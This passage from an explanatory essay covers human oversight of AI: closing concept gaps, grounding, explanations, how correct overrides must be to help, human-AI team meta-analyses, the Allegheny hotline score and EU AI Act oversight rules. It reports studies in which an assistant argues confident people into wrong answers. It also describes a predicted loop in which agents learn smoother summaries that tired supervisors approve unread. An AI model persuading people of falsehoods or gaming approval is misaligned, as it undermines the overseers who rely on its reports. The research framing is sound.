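| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle shows the difficulty the players faced. A grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which tempts Black to push a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn push slightly weakens Black's king. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and is better only because of that weakness; otherwise White would be lost. The player who studied this concept improved from none out of four to two out of four.

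The improvement is encouraging, but I would be a bit cautious about what caused it.

The grandmasters had no comparison group, unlike the machine students, whose comparison group trained on random positions. Seeing any set of AlphaZero's solutions might have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think top players are less easily influenced in this way. The puzzles also varied in difficulty. But in their comments on the later puzzles, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another, so they may have learned more than their scores suggest.

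The 2023 version describes one player who didn't learn the concept of accepting less material in exchange for space. The player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one because Black could try to hold on to the extra material. The player had seen the idea but gave it less weight than AlphaZero did.

The main limit for steering is that the concepts have no names. The researchers could only roughly describe one of them, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. A player who has learned it may be better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, which is useful to a supervisor. But it is hard to tell a machine that it is applying a concept too broadly when the concept has no name.

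### Giving machines human categories

Changing the machine can also close a concept gap. Concept bottleneck models do this by forcing a classifier to use a list of human terms. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) presents a looser method that changes what an image model treats as similar without giving it a list.

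Image models are often good at small distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, but poor at large ones. People group lizards with other animals, but one standard model placed them near plants and fruit because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

Psychologists measure such groupings by showing someone three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. A model can take the same test. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, computes a similarity s for each pair, and converts the similarities into probabilities:

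probability that a pair belongs together = e^(s of that pair) / (sum of e^s over the three pairs)

Suppose a model gives lizard and fern a similarity of 2, lizard and dog 1, and dog and fern 0. The probabilities for these pairs are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the model picks the dog as the odd one out, while most people would pick the fern.

The researchers used 4.7 million human answers about pictures of 1,854 objects to adjust a large image model, the teacher, so that its probabilities matched people's, including how divided people were. Collecting enough human answers to retrain many models would be very expensive, so the teacher answered ten million new questions instead. They then trained other models on the teacher's answers.

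The team also collected new human judgements at three levels. The scores below show how often a model agreed with the majority of people. Guessing would score 33%.

| Level | Before | After | One person against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories, such as animals and plants | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundaries between categories | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

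The weakest model was barely better than guessing on the broad categories. After training, the models agreed with the majority more often than a typical person did, which is possible because a majority vote removes individual quirks. The models also became uncertain about the same broad questions that people were slow to answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two now-old Google language models that can process images, did about as well as the better untrained image models.

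Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't test whether people could steer the new models more easily. The closest evidence is a test in which a model had to learn each category from one labelled picture, and scores improved in 32 of 40 cases. A single label is a bit like a single correction, because the model has to generalize from either one to other pictures. A correction about a lizard, for example, is more useful if the model also applies it to snakes but not to ferns.

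The method has to be applied before the system is in use, and it captures only a general sense of similarity. A plastic bag and a rock in the road are very different to a driver, though someone sorting pictures might group both as rubbish. The researchers note that their models don't account for this kind of context, and that people from different cultures may group things differently.

### Common ground

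People usually close these gaps as they talk, rather than before they start working together. Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford, used the term common ground for what people in a conversation all know and know they share. If the traveller and her agent have both read the email about the new opening time, but neither can tell that the other has, the email isn't common ground. She may waste time explaining it, or assume that the agent has missed it.

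In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), Clark and Susan Brennan described how people add to their common ground. For a statement to become part of that ground, both sides need reason to believe that the listener has understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. A sensible next step by the listener is much stronger evidence of this than a nod.

Common ground also saves effort. In a 1986 experiment by Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, one student told another how to arrange twelve abstract figures, and neither could see the other's. Each pair did this six times. At first, the student giving directions used about 41 words per figure, describing one as somebody skating with their arms out. By the last round, the average was about eight words, and "the ice skater" was enough to identify that figure. A person steering a machine would benefit from the same kind of shorthand, especially when the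 machine is about to act.

Language models have been rather bad at this. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues compared conversations between people with logs of people using chatbots. The models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Early failures of this kind predicted later breakdowns in the conversation. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) tested seven vision-language models on recordings of pairs of people matching objects over several rounds. The people developed shorthand, but none of the models got consistently better at following it.

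Some of this has probably changed, since Claude Code asks for clarification more often than its users interrupt it. But an agent also has to act on what the user tells it. The web agent that acknowledged the new starting point at Randyland but left the old one in the form had not shown understanding by Clark's standard. To see whether a correction has got through, a user can check the agent's next action rather than rely on its reply.

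### Showing people the task or explaining the answer

If shared knowledge matters so much, showing people the facts behind a recommendation might be better than explaining how the machine reached it. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared the two approaches with 180 people recruited online.

Each participant commanded a spacecraft orbiting Mars and had to decide whether to land a probe or abort. They looked at six charts of the planned descent, made a decision, saw the recommendation of an "AI Mission Computer", and made a final decision. They did this ten times. The computer was a script that gave the right answer 60% of the time and failed in particular kinds of weather.

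One group got only the recommendations. A second group first saw three screens about the situation, covering position, atmosphere and weather, and the angle of entry. A third got a one-sentence explanation supporting each recommendation, even when the recommendation was wrong. The last group got both the screens and the explanations.

People with no extra help made the right final decision about 70% of the time, and each of the other groups did so about 80% of the time. The three kinds of help didn't differ significantly. Even with help, people accepted roughly 40% of the wrong recommendations.

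Explanations alone made people somewhat more likely to switch to the computer's answer. People who saw the context relied on the computer less and were better at identifying when it failed. This supports sharing context, but less strongly than it seems. The computer failed in certain weather, and only the groups with context saw the weather, so the others had little chance of working out the pattern. The paper also reports a p-value far below 0.0001 for the differences in switching, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.02. Two of the four groups came from earlier experiments, so not everyone was assigned at random from the same pool.

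The design still suggests that designers who know which conditions make a system unreliable should show people those conditions before the recommendation. An explanation that always argues for the system's answer is a poor substitute. Evaluative AI avoids that fault differently, by showing evidence for and against several hypotheses.

### Saying which part of the reasoning is wrong

A person who has the facts still needs a way to tell the machine where it went wrong. *Rationalize* (Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people and AI systems describe their reasoning with the same eight elements, taken from a well-known framework for teaching critical thinking: purpose, question, information, concepts, assumptions, inferences, implications and point of view. The user can then object to one element instead of rejecting the whole answer.

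The most important elements depend on what the human and the machine are doing. The proposal pairs four human roles with four machine roles, and a team can move between them in a single session.

| Person and machine | On the Lisbon trip | What they most need to make explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer and Guide | She wonders whether to make a holiday of it, and the agent suggests options | Purpose, question, point of view |
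| Investigator and Informant | She asks how often the flight is late, and the agent finds out | Information, inferences, implications |
| Teacher and Student | She explains what she means by "rested" | Concepts, assumptions, information |
| Judge and Advocate | She decides whether to pay, and the agent sets out the case for each flight | Implications, assumptions, point of view |

The elements correspond quite well to the four gaps. "You're missing the new opening time" is about information, "your idea of a convenient flight is too narrow" is about concepts, "you shouldn't plan for the average delay" is about an inference, and "I care more about being on time than about the price" is about purpose. Any of these would give an agent a much better idea of what to change than a thumbs down would.

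Dasgupta and colleagues present a framework and a research agenda but no user study. Earlier findings suggest two possible problems with the framework. People who used Hippo answered its questions but rarely edited its reasoning unprompted, so users probably wouldn't fill in a blank form with eight elements. And a language model's stated assumptions may not be the ones that produced its answer. The framework treats a network's built-in tendencies as the counterpart to human assumptions, but users can't simply get a list of these tendencies from the network.

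### Whether machines should reason as people do

Narrowing the gap between human and machine reasoning might sacrifice something valuable. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without learning from people, and some of its best ideas go against principles that human players learn as children. A version trained to prioritize the same things as grandmasters might never have considered giving up the queen.

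Differences between human and machine reasoning can also help catch mistakes. Suppose a doctor and a classifier each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18% of cases, so the doctor knows which cases to recheck, and both are wrong on only 1%. If the classifier has learned to make exactly the doctor's mistakes, they never disagree, and the full 10% goes unnoticed. Muttenthaler and colleagues similarly write that human judgement has many flaws, so matching it perfectly may not always be desirable.

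The usual reply is that a machine's reasoning can be explained to people without making the machine reason like them. Fetch kept its four-step plan, and only the person's beliefs changed. Schut and colleagues left AlphaZero as it was and taught the grandmasters. Even when researchers did change the machine, its performance didn't have to suffer. The image models with more humanlike categories also did better on most of the practical tests, including a set of photographs chosen because models tend to get them wrong, so people's broad categories seem to be good ones to copy.

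This reply seems right, but translation has limits. Some of AlphaZero's advantage comes from calculating far more than a person can, and no explanation can give a person that capacity. Its goals also differ from a human player's. Schut and colleagues point out that its training included no penalty for long games, so it sometimes wins slowly where a person would simplify the position and finish sooner. It also assumes that its opponent will play perfectly, while people set traps. A player who fully understood AlphaZero's plan could still reasonably prefer a different one.

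When a machine can't explain its best plan in a way a person can check, it can instead choose a plan that already makes sense to them. Chakraborti and colleagues describe this as the alternative to explanation, and note that it may mean accepting a worse plan. Doing so would usually be a waste in chess, but it is easier to justify for a robot working next to someone who may need to stop it, because that person can tell sooner that something has gone wrong if they know what the robot should be doing.

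## Whether human intervention improves decisions

A person who understands a machine's plan well enough to stop it can still stop it for a bad reason. The goal is appropriate reliance: accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The number of interventions is a poor measure of appropriate reliance because it includes mistaken interventions.

### Right and wrong overrides

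Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. Three supervisors each check all its answers.

| Supervisor | Wrong answers fixed (of 10) | Right answers spoiled (of 90) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Overrides 6 answers | 4 | 2 | 92% |
| Overrides 23 answers | 8 | 15 | 83% |

The busiest supervisor catches twice as many mistakes as the one who makes six overrides, but does worse than somebody who never looks at the answers. In general, if the machine is right with probability a, and a person fixes a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share h of its right ones,

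final accuracy = a + (1 − a)c − ah

Overriding raises accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than ah. This means c must be more than nine times h for a machine that is right 90% of the time, and more than 99 times h for one that is right 99% of the time. With the same c and h, the supervisor who made six overrides would lower the more accurate machine's accuracy from 99% to about 97%. A person's overrides can therefore become harmful as the machine improves, even if the person's skill stays the same.

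Whether supervision helps depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as on accuracy. If missing a machine's error does more than about twice as much harm as overturning a correct decision, even the busiest supervisor is better than none. A car deciding whether to pass a school bus easily meets that condition.

### People, AI and both together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. This produced 370 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' g, which is roughly

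g = (average score of the combination − average score it is compared with) / standard deviation

| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

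People usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with that baseline, the combination did worse at making decisions and better at creating content, and the difference between these two results is statistically significant. The gain for creating content could still be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 effect sizes.

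Two experiments with the same design tested people on spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, with an AI that was 73% accurate on both tasks. On the reviews, people alone scored 55%, barely better than chance, and people with the AI scored 69%. On the birds, people alone scored 81%, and people with the AI scored 90%. If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. So people came close to getting all they could out of the AI on birds but fell far short on reviews.

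Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, which may be another, simpler reason. Someone who is already better than the AI gains from any useful hint, while someone who is worse has to defer almost every time just to match it.

The baseline is also demanding. It assumes that an organisation knows in advance whether its staff or its software is better, and that it would be free to use the software alone. Most of the experiments tested older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect, so it seemed possible that the loss would disappear with newer systems.

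So far, people working with AI have not, on average, outperformed the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search for, read and code experiments on generative AI. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because fewer than a tenth of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

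The update found better results when people and AI divided the work than when both made the whole decision. The 2024 review had suggested this, but only three of its experiments had tested a division fixed in advance. The association in the update doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, but it is plausible, because a person who handles a separate part of the job can't replace the machine's correct answers with wrong ones.

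### Advice or conversation

In most of the older experiments, people received the AI's advice but could not discuss it with the AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with a chatbot they could talk to. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and Llama-3.1-8B alone got 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimated that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama raised it by 16.

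Surprisingly, a model that performed worse than its users still helped them a lot. People improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer by itself, so they weren't just copying. Users changed a wrong answer to a right one on an estimated 29% of questions with GPT-4o and 25% with Llama, and a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6% and 12.3%, respectively.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older data set, in which 1,621 people worked alone or with fixed advice and explanations. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who didn't. Those who saw the advice achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement they would have had by always siding with whichever was right, themselves or the AI.

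Conversation may well explain the difference, since a user can ask a chatbot to check one step or tell it that it has misunderstood. But the two data sets also differed in their tasks and AI systems, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Both chatbots are also old now. If a model got 95% of such questions right, a person would have far fewer errors to correct and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

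### Call screeners and a faulty risk score

In August 2016 the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The score estimated how likely the children were to end up in care or be the subject of another call. Staff still decided whether to investigate, but if the predicted risk of a child going into care was high enough, the system marked the investigation as mandatory, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

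Because of a fault, the software sometimes pulled the wrong information from the county's database, often a zero instead of the real value, so some of the scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the correct scores and compared them with what the screeners did in 11,802 cases.

The screeners paid attention to the tool but didn't follow it blindly. They investigated 58% of the highest-risk cases before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Even when the displayed risk of a child going into care was more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to investigate as when the system marked investigation as mandatory.

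Screeners did less well at spotting scores that were too high. When the system wrongly marked an investigation as mandatory, they still went ahead 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all cases marked mandatory. They may have caught some of the other 43% by luck, since they also turned down many correctly marked cases. They sometimes had good reasons for doing so, because risk was only one of the things they had to consider.

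A "wrong" score here is one that differed from what the model would have calculated with the right data, not necessarily one that was wrong about the child. However, the visits that followed support the same conclusion. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those with underestimated scores and to 15% of the others. Nobody visited the families in the calls that screeners turned down, so the study can't show how many children the screeners missed.

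De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result to several factors. Screeners had heard the call, and they could look up the original records and had time to do so. They had also learned the job before the tool existed and were allowed to disagree with it. The fault was also unusually easy for people to correct, because the right data was on another screen. If the data had been right but the model had weighted it wrongly, the screeners might not have noticed. It is also unclear whether people who joined after 2016 would have done as well.

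De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Alex Albright, which found that the gap between Black and white defendants' incarceration rates in Kentucky grew after judges began to see risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, screeners' adherence to the tool didn't differ by race in a way that would have worsened existing disparities.

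Judges can also have private knowledge, and some use it well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm's recommendations, possibly because they were better at identifying what mattered in the additional information. But a right to override goes to all judges, including those who use it badly. People may also intervene in the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, when appropriate reliance would make them more likely to.

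### Letting people adjust the answer

Psychologists define automation bias as the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence that it has made a mistake. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to drop an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than the person.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested a way to reduce people's reluctance to use algorithms. In three studies, people with an incentive to forecast accurately could use either their own forecasts or those of an imperfect, expert-built algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even if they could make only very small changes, and they performed better as a result.

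This doesn't show that the changes themselves were improvements. Suppose people's own forecasts are off by 20 points on average and the algorithm's by 15, and that people's tinkering makes the algorithm slightly worse, at 16. If half of them would use a fixed algorithm and 80% would use an adjustable one, the average errors are

fixed: 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 20 = 17.5

adjustable: 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 20 = 16.8

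Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts can be worthwhile even if the adjusted forecasts are less accurate on average, because it persuades more people to use the algorithm. If everyone had to use it unchanged, the error would be 15. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people will knowingly give up some accuracy for some control.

A tight limit on how far people can change a forecast keeps the damage small, but it also prevents them from fixing a large error. A screener who could move the Allegheny score by only two points could not have corrected one that was 12 points too low. The finding in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* is therefore most useful for forecasts where the algorithm is reliably better, and least useful in the emergencies for which people usually want an override. The finding is also slightly uncomfortable, since a designer could offer a control that does almost nothing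 simply to make people more compliant.

### When good reasons support a wrong answer

Showing people the machine's reasoning may improve their overrides, but it can also lead them to abandon a right answer. In Hippo, for example, working through a model's reasons made some people less cautious about its answers.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether an assistant could change people's minds after they had answered survey questions. In the final trials, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer, on questions where people had been 95% confident on average. They came to agree with it 29% of the time. An assistant that could hold a conversation succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a fixed hint. Conversation may have helped Riedl and Weidmann's users reach the right answers, but it evidently also helps an assistant persuade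 people of wrong ones.

The experiment compared conversation with hints, so it provides less evidence about how to lay out a reasoning trace. But *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that earlier research found a similar effect with explanations, which often make a system seem more reliable even when they are wrong.

This seems to conflict with the 2026 meta-analysis, in which AI helped people more when it explained itself. Both can be true. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and explanations make people accept 85% of its answers instead of 70%, whether right or wrong. People's accuracy then rises:

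without explanations: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

with explanations: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71%

With the explanations, people make better decisions on average but catch only 15% of the AI's errors, down from 30%. The explanations have therefore made oversight worse when a person's job is to catch errors.

People probably make better use of a machine's advice if they find out afterwards whether it was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review. When people got both explanations and feedback on outcomes, the person and machine together tended to do better than the better of the two alone. When people got explanations without feedback, the combination tended to do worse. Other differences between the studies may be responsible, but the pattern is plausible because without feedback a person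 can learn only how convincing an explanation sounds. Feedback is also easier to get for some decisions than others. The traveller to Lisbon will know by ten on Tuesday whether 50 minutes was enough, while a child-welfare screener who turns down a call may never find out whether that was right.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

People may also get worse at overriding the more they rely on the machine. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this is already happening with AI agents. Their argument goes roughly like this:

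1. Nobody can test everything an agent might do in advance, so somebody has to supervise it while it runs.
2. Supervising it well takes attention, critical judgement, knowledge of the task and a grasp of what the agent is doing.
3. Long use of automation weakens all of these.
4. Agents today make this worse, because they produce more than anyone can read and ask for one approval after another.
5. So supervising an agent gradually makes a person less able to supervise it.

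The third premise goes back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the rare, difficult cases it leaves to them. Mitchell and colleagues add evidence from people's use of AI. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents tend to rely on an agent's plan to predict what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Programmers have also complained that this work is stultifying. People who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions.

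They also describe a feedback loop. A tired supervisor approves any summary that reads smoothly. If a company then counts approvals as successes when training the next version, the agent learns to write smoother summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

There is strong evidence that people skim and take shortcuts. The evidence that they lose skills they once had is weaker, at least for agents, which haven't existed long enough for anyone to follow their users for years. Brain connectivity during one kind of task is weak evidence of whether someone can catch a bad payment. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI corrected people's false beliefs but gave them no lasting skill at spotting new ones. That is a failure to learn, which is a problem for beginners, rather than the loss of an existing skill. The feedback loop is only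 a prediction, though a reasonable one given how readily people come to agree with a confident assistant.

In usage records, experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users do. This is partial evidence against the idea that people simply give in to agents and stop intervening, since interruptions should then become rarer with experience.

However, they also approve fewer actions one by one, and the records don't show whether their interruptions were right. The busiest supervisor in the table above would look very engaged in such data. Programmers who have used Claude Code hundreds of times mostly learned to program without it, just as the screeners learned their job before the risk score was introduced. A better test will be how well people intervene when they have never done the work by hand.

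Mitchell and colleagues argue against the hope that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The second argument is better, because a supervisor who has learned where one model goes wrong may have to start again with the next.

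Their remedies are worth taking seriously even if the argument about lost skills turns out to be overstated. Some slow the person down at important moments:

- The person writes down their own decision before seeing the agent's.
- The agent asks what assumption an approval rests on.
- The agent completes a batch of related work and presents it for a single review, so there are fewer approvals and each one means more.

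Some measures are up to the employer, such as breaks, regular practice without AI, and not letting somebody approve work if they benefit from its approval.

The first of these probably isn't enough by itself. People in Srivastava and Feigh's Mars experiment decided first and still accepted many of the computer's wrong recommendations. The people whom an assistant argued out of right answers had also committed to those answers beforehand, with great confidence.

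Planting known errors looks more promising because it measures c, the share of mistakes a supervisor catches. An employer might slip 20 wrong actions into an agent's output over a month. If the supervisor catches 12, the best estimate of c is 60%, though with so few tests the true figure could be between about 40% and 80%. The employer would also need to audit how often supervisors override the agent's correct actions, or people could pass the test by rejecting everything. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people often dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI.

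### What real control takes

The evidence suggests that a person needs at least four things to control a machine's decisions: information, time, competence and the power to act. The Allegheny screeners had all four. The information has to include something besides the machine's own account, such as the phone call and county records the screeners had, and the person needs enough time to examine it. Competence includes more than skill at the task. Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at working out what the AI knew got more out of it, though they were no better at answering the questions alone.

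Power without the other three can be dangerous. The assistant in Michigan who answered "No" about the school bus had enough power to set a car moving. Even all four together don't guarantee a good decision, because a well-informed judge with plenty of time can still treat Black and white defendants differently.

Philosophers have approached control from the other end, by asking what the whole system must be like. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, took up a term from the debate about autonomous weapons and proposed two necessary conditions:

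- **Tracking.** The system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** It must always be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or operation. That person should understand the system and their own moral responsibility for it.

A system can meet the tracking condition without anyone intervening. A driverless car meets it when it stops for a school bus because children may be crossing, even if nobody is watching. A car that drives into a closed lane fails it, no matter how many assistants are on duty. The condition is useful because it shows that control is not the same as having someone at a screen. *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* applies it to self-driving cars as well as weapons.

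Tracing is closer to the four conditions. Suppose a company has its newest employee approve 500 agent actions an hour. Every action formally traces back to a person, but the employee has about seven seconds for each and may not understand any of them, so the responsibility belongs with whoever designed the job. If Mitchell and colleagues are right about lost skills, eventually nobody in the company may understand the work well enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

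Neither tracking nor tracing guarantees that the person affected can change anything. A booking agent could satisfy tracking by responding perfectly to the reasons of the airline that deployed it, and satisfy tracing because a named engineer answers for its behaviour, but the traveller could still have no way to tell it about the passport queue.

### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act legally requires some of this for high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education and policing. A travel agent for consumers probably isn't high-risk. The current text on human oversight, available on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers the four conditions unevenly.

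| Condition | What Article 14 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output | Whether they can see evidence from any other source |
| Time | They can stop the system, and it halts in a safe state | How long they get to consider an ordinary decision |
| Competence | They can stay aware of automation bias | Whether being aware of it helps |
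| Power | They can ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system | Whether their employer rewards or punishes them for doing so |

The requirement of a safe state means more than halting the system, since a car that stops in the middle of a junction is not safe. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

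*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises the Act's rule on automation bias. The rule requires companies that make AI systems to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but the bias occurs in the organisations that use the systems, where workload and pressure also affect it. Article 26 separately requires those organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. The paper also points out that it would be hard to prove that automation bias had affected a particular decision, because for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been.

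None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, but the EU postponed them a week before that date. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities that use them must comply by 2 August 2030. The law that postponed the duties also removes machinery, including many industrial robots, from the direct scope of Article 14. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

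Article 14 also sets no minimum for the share of a system's errors that an overseer should be able to catch. Technical standards could set one, and Laux and Ruschemeier want them to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. But the standards are late, and the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists their lateness as one reason for the delay.
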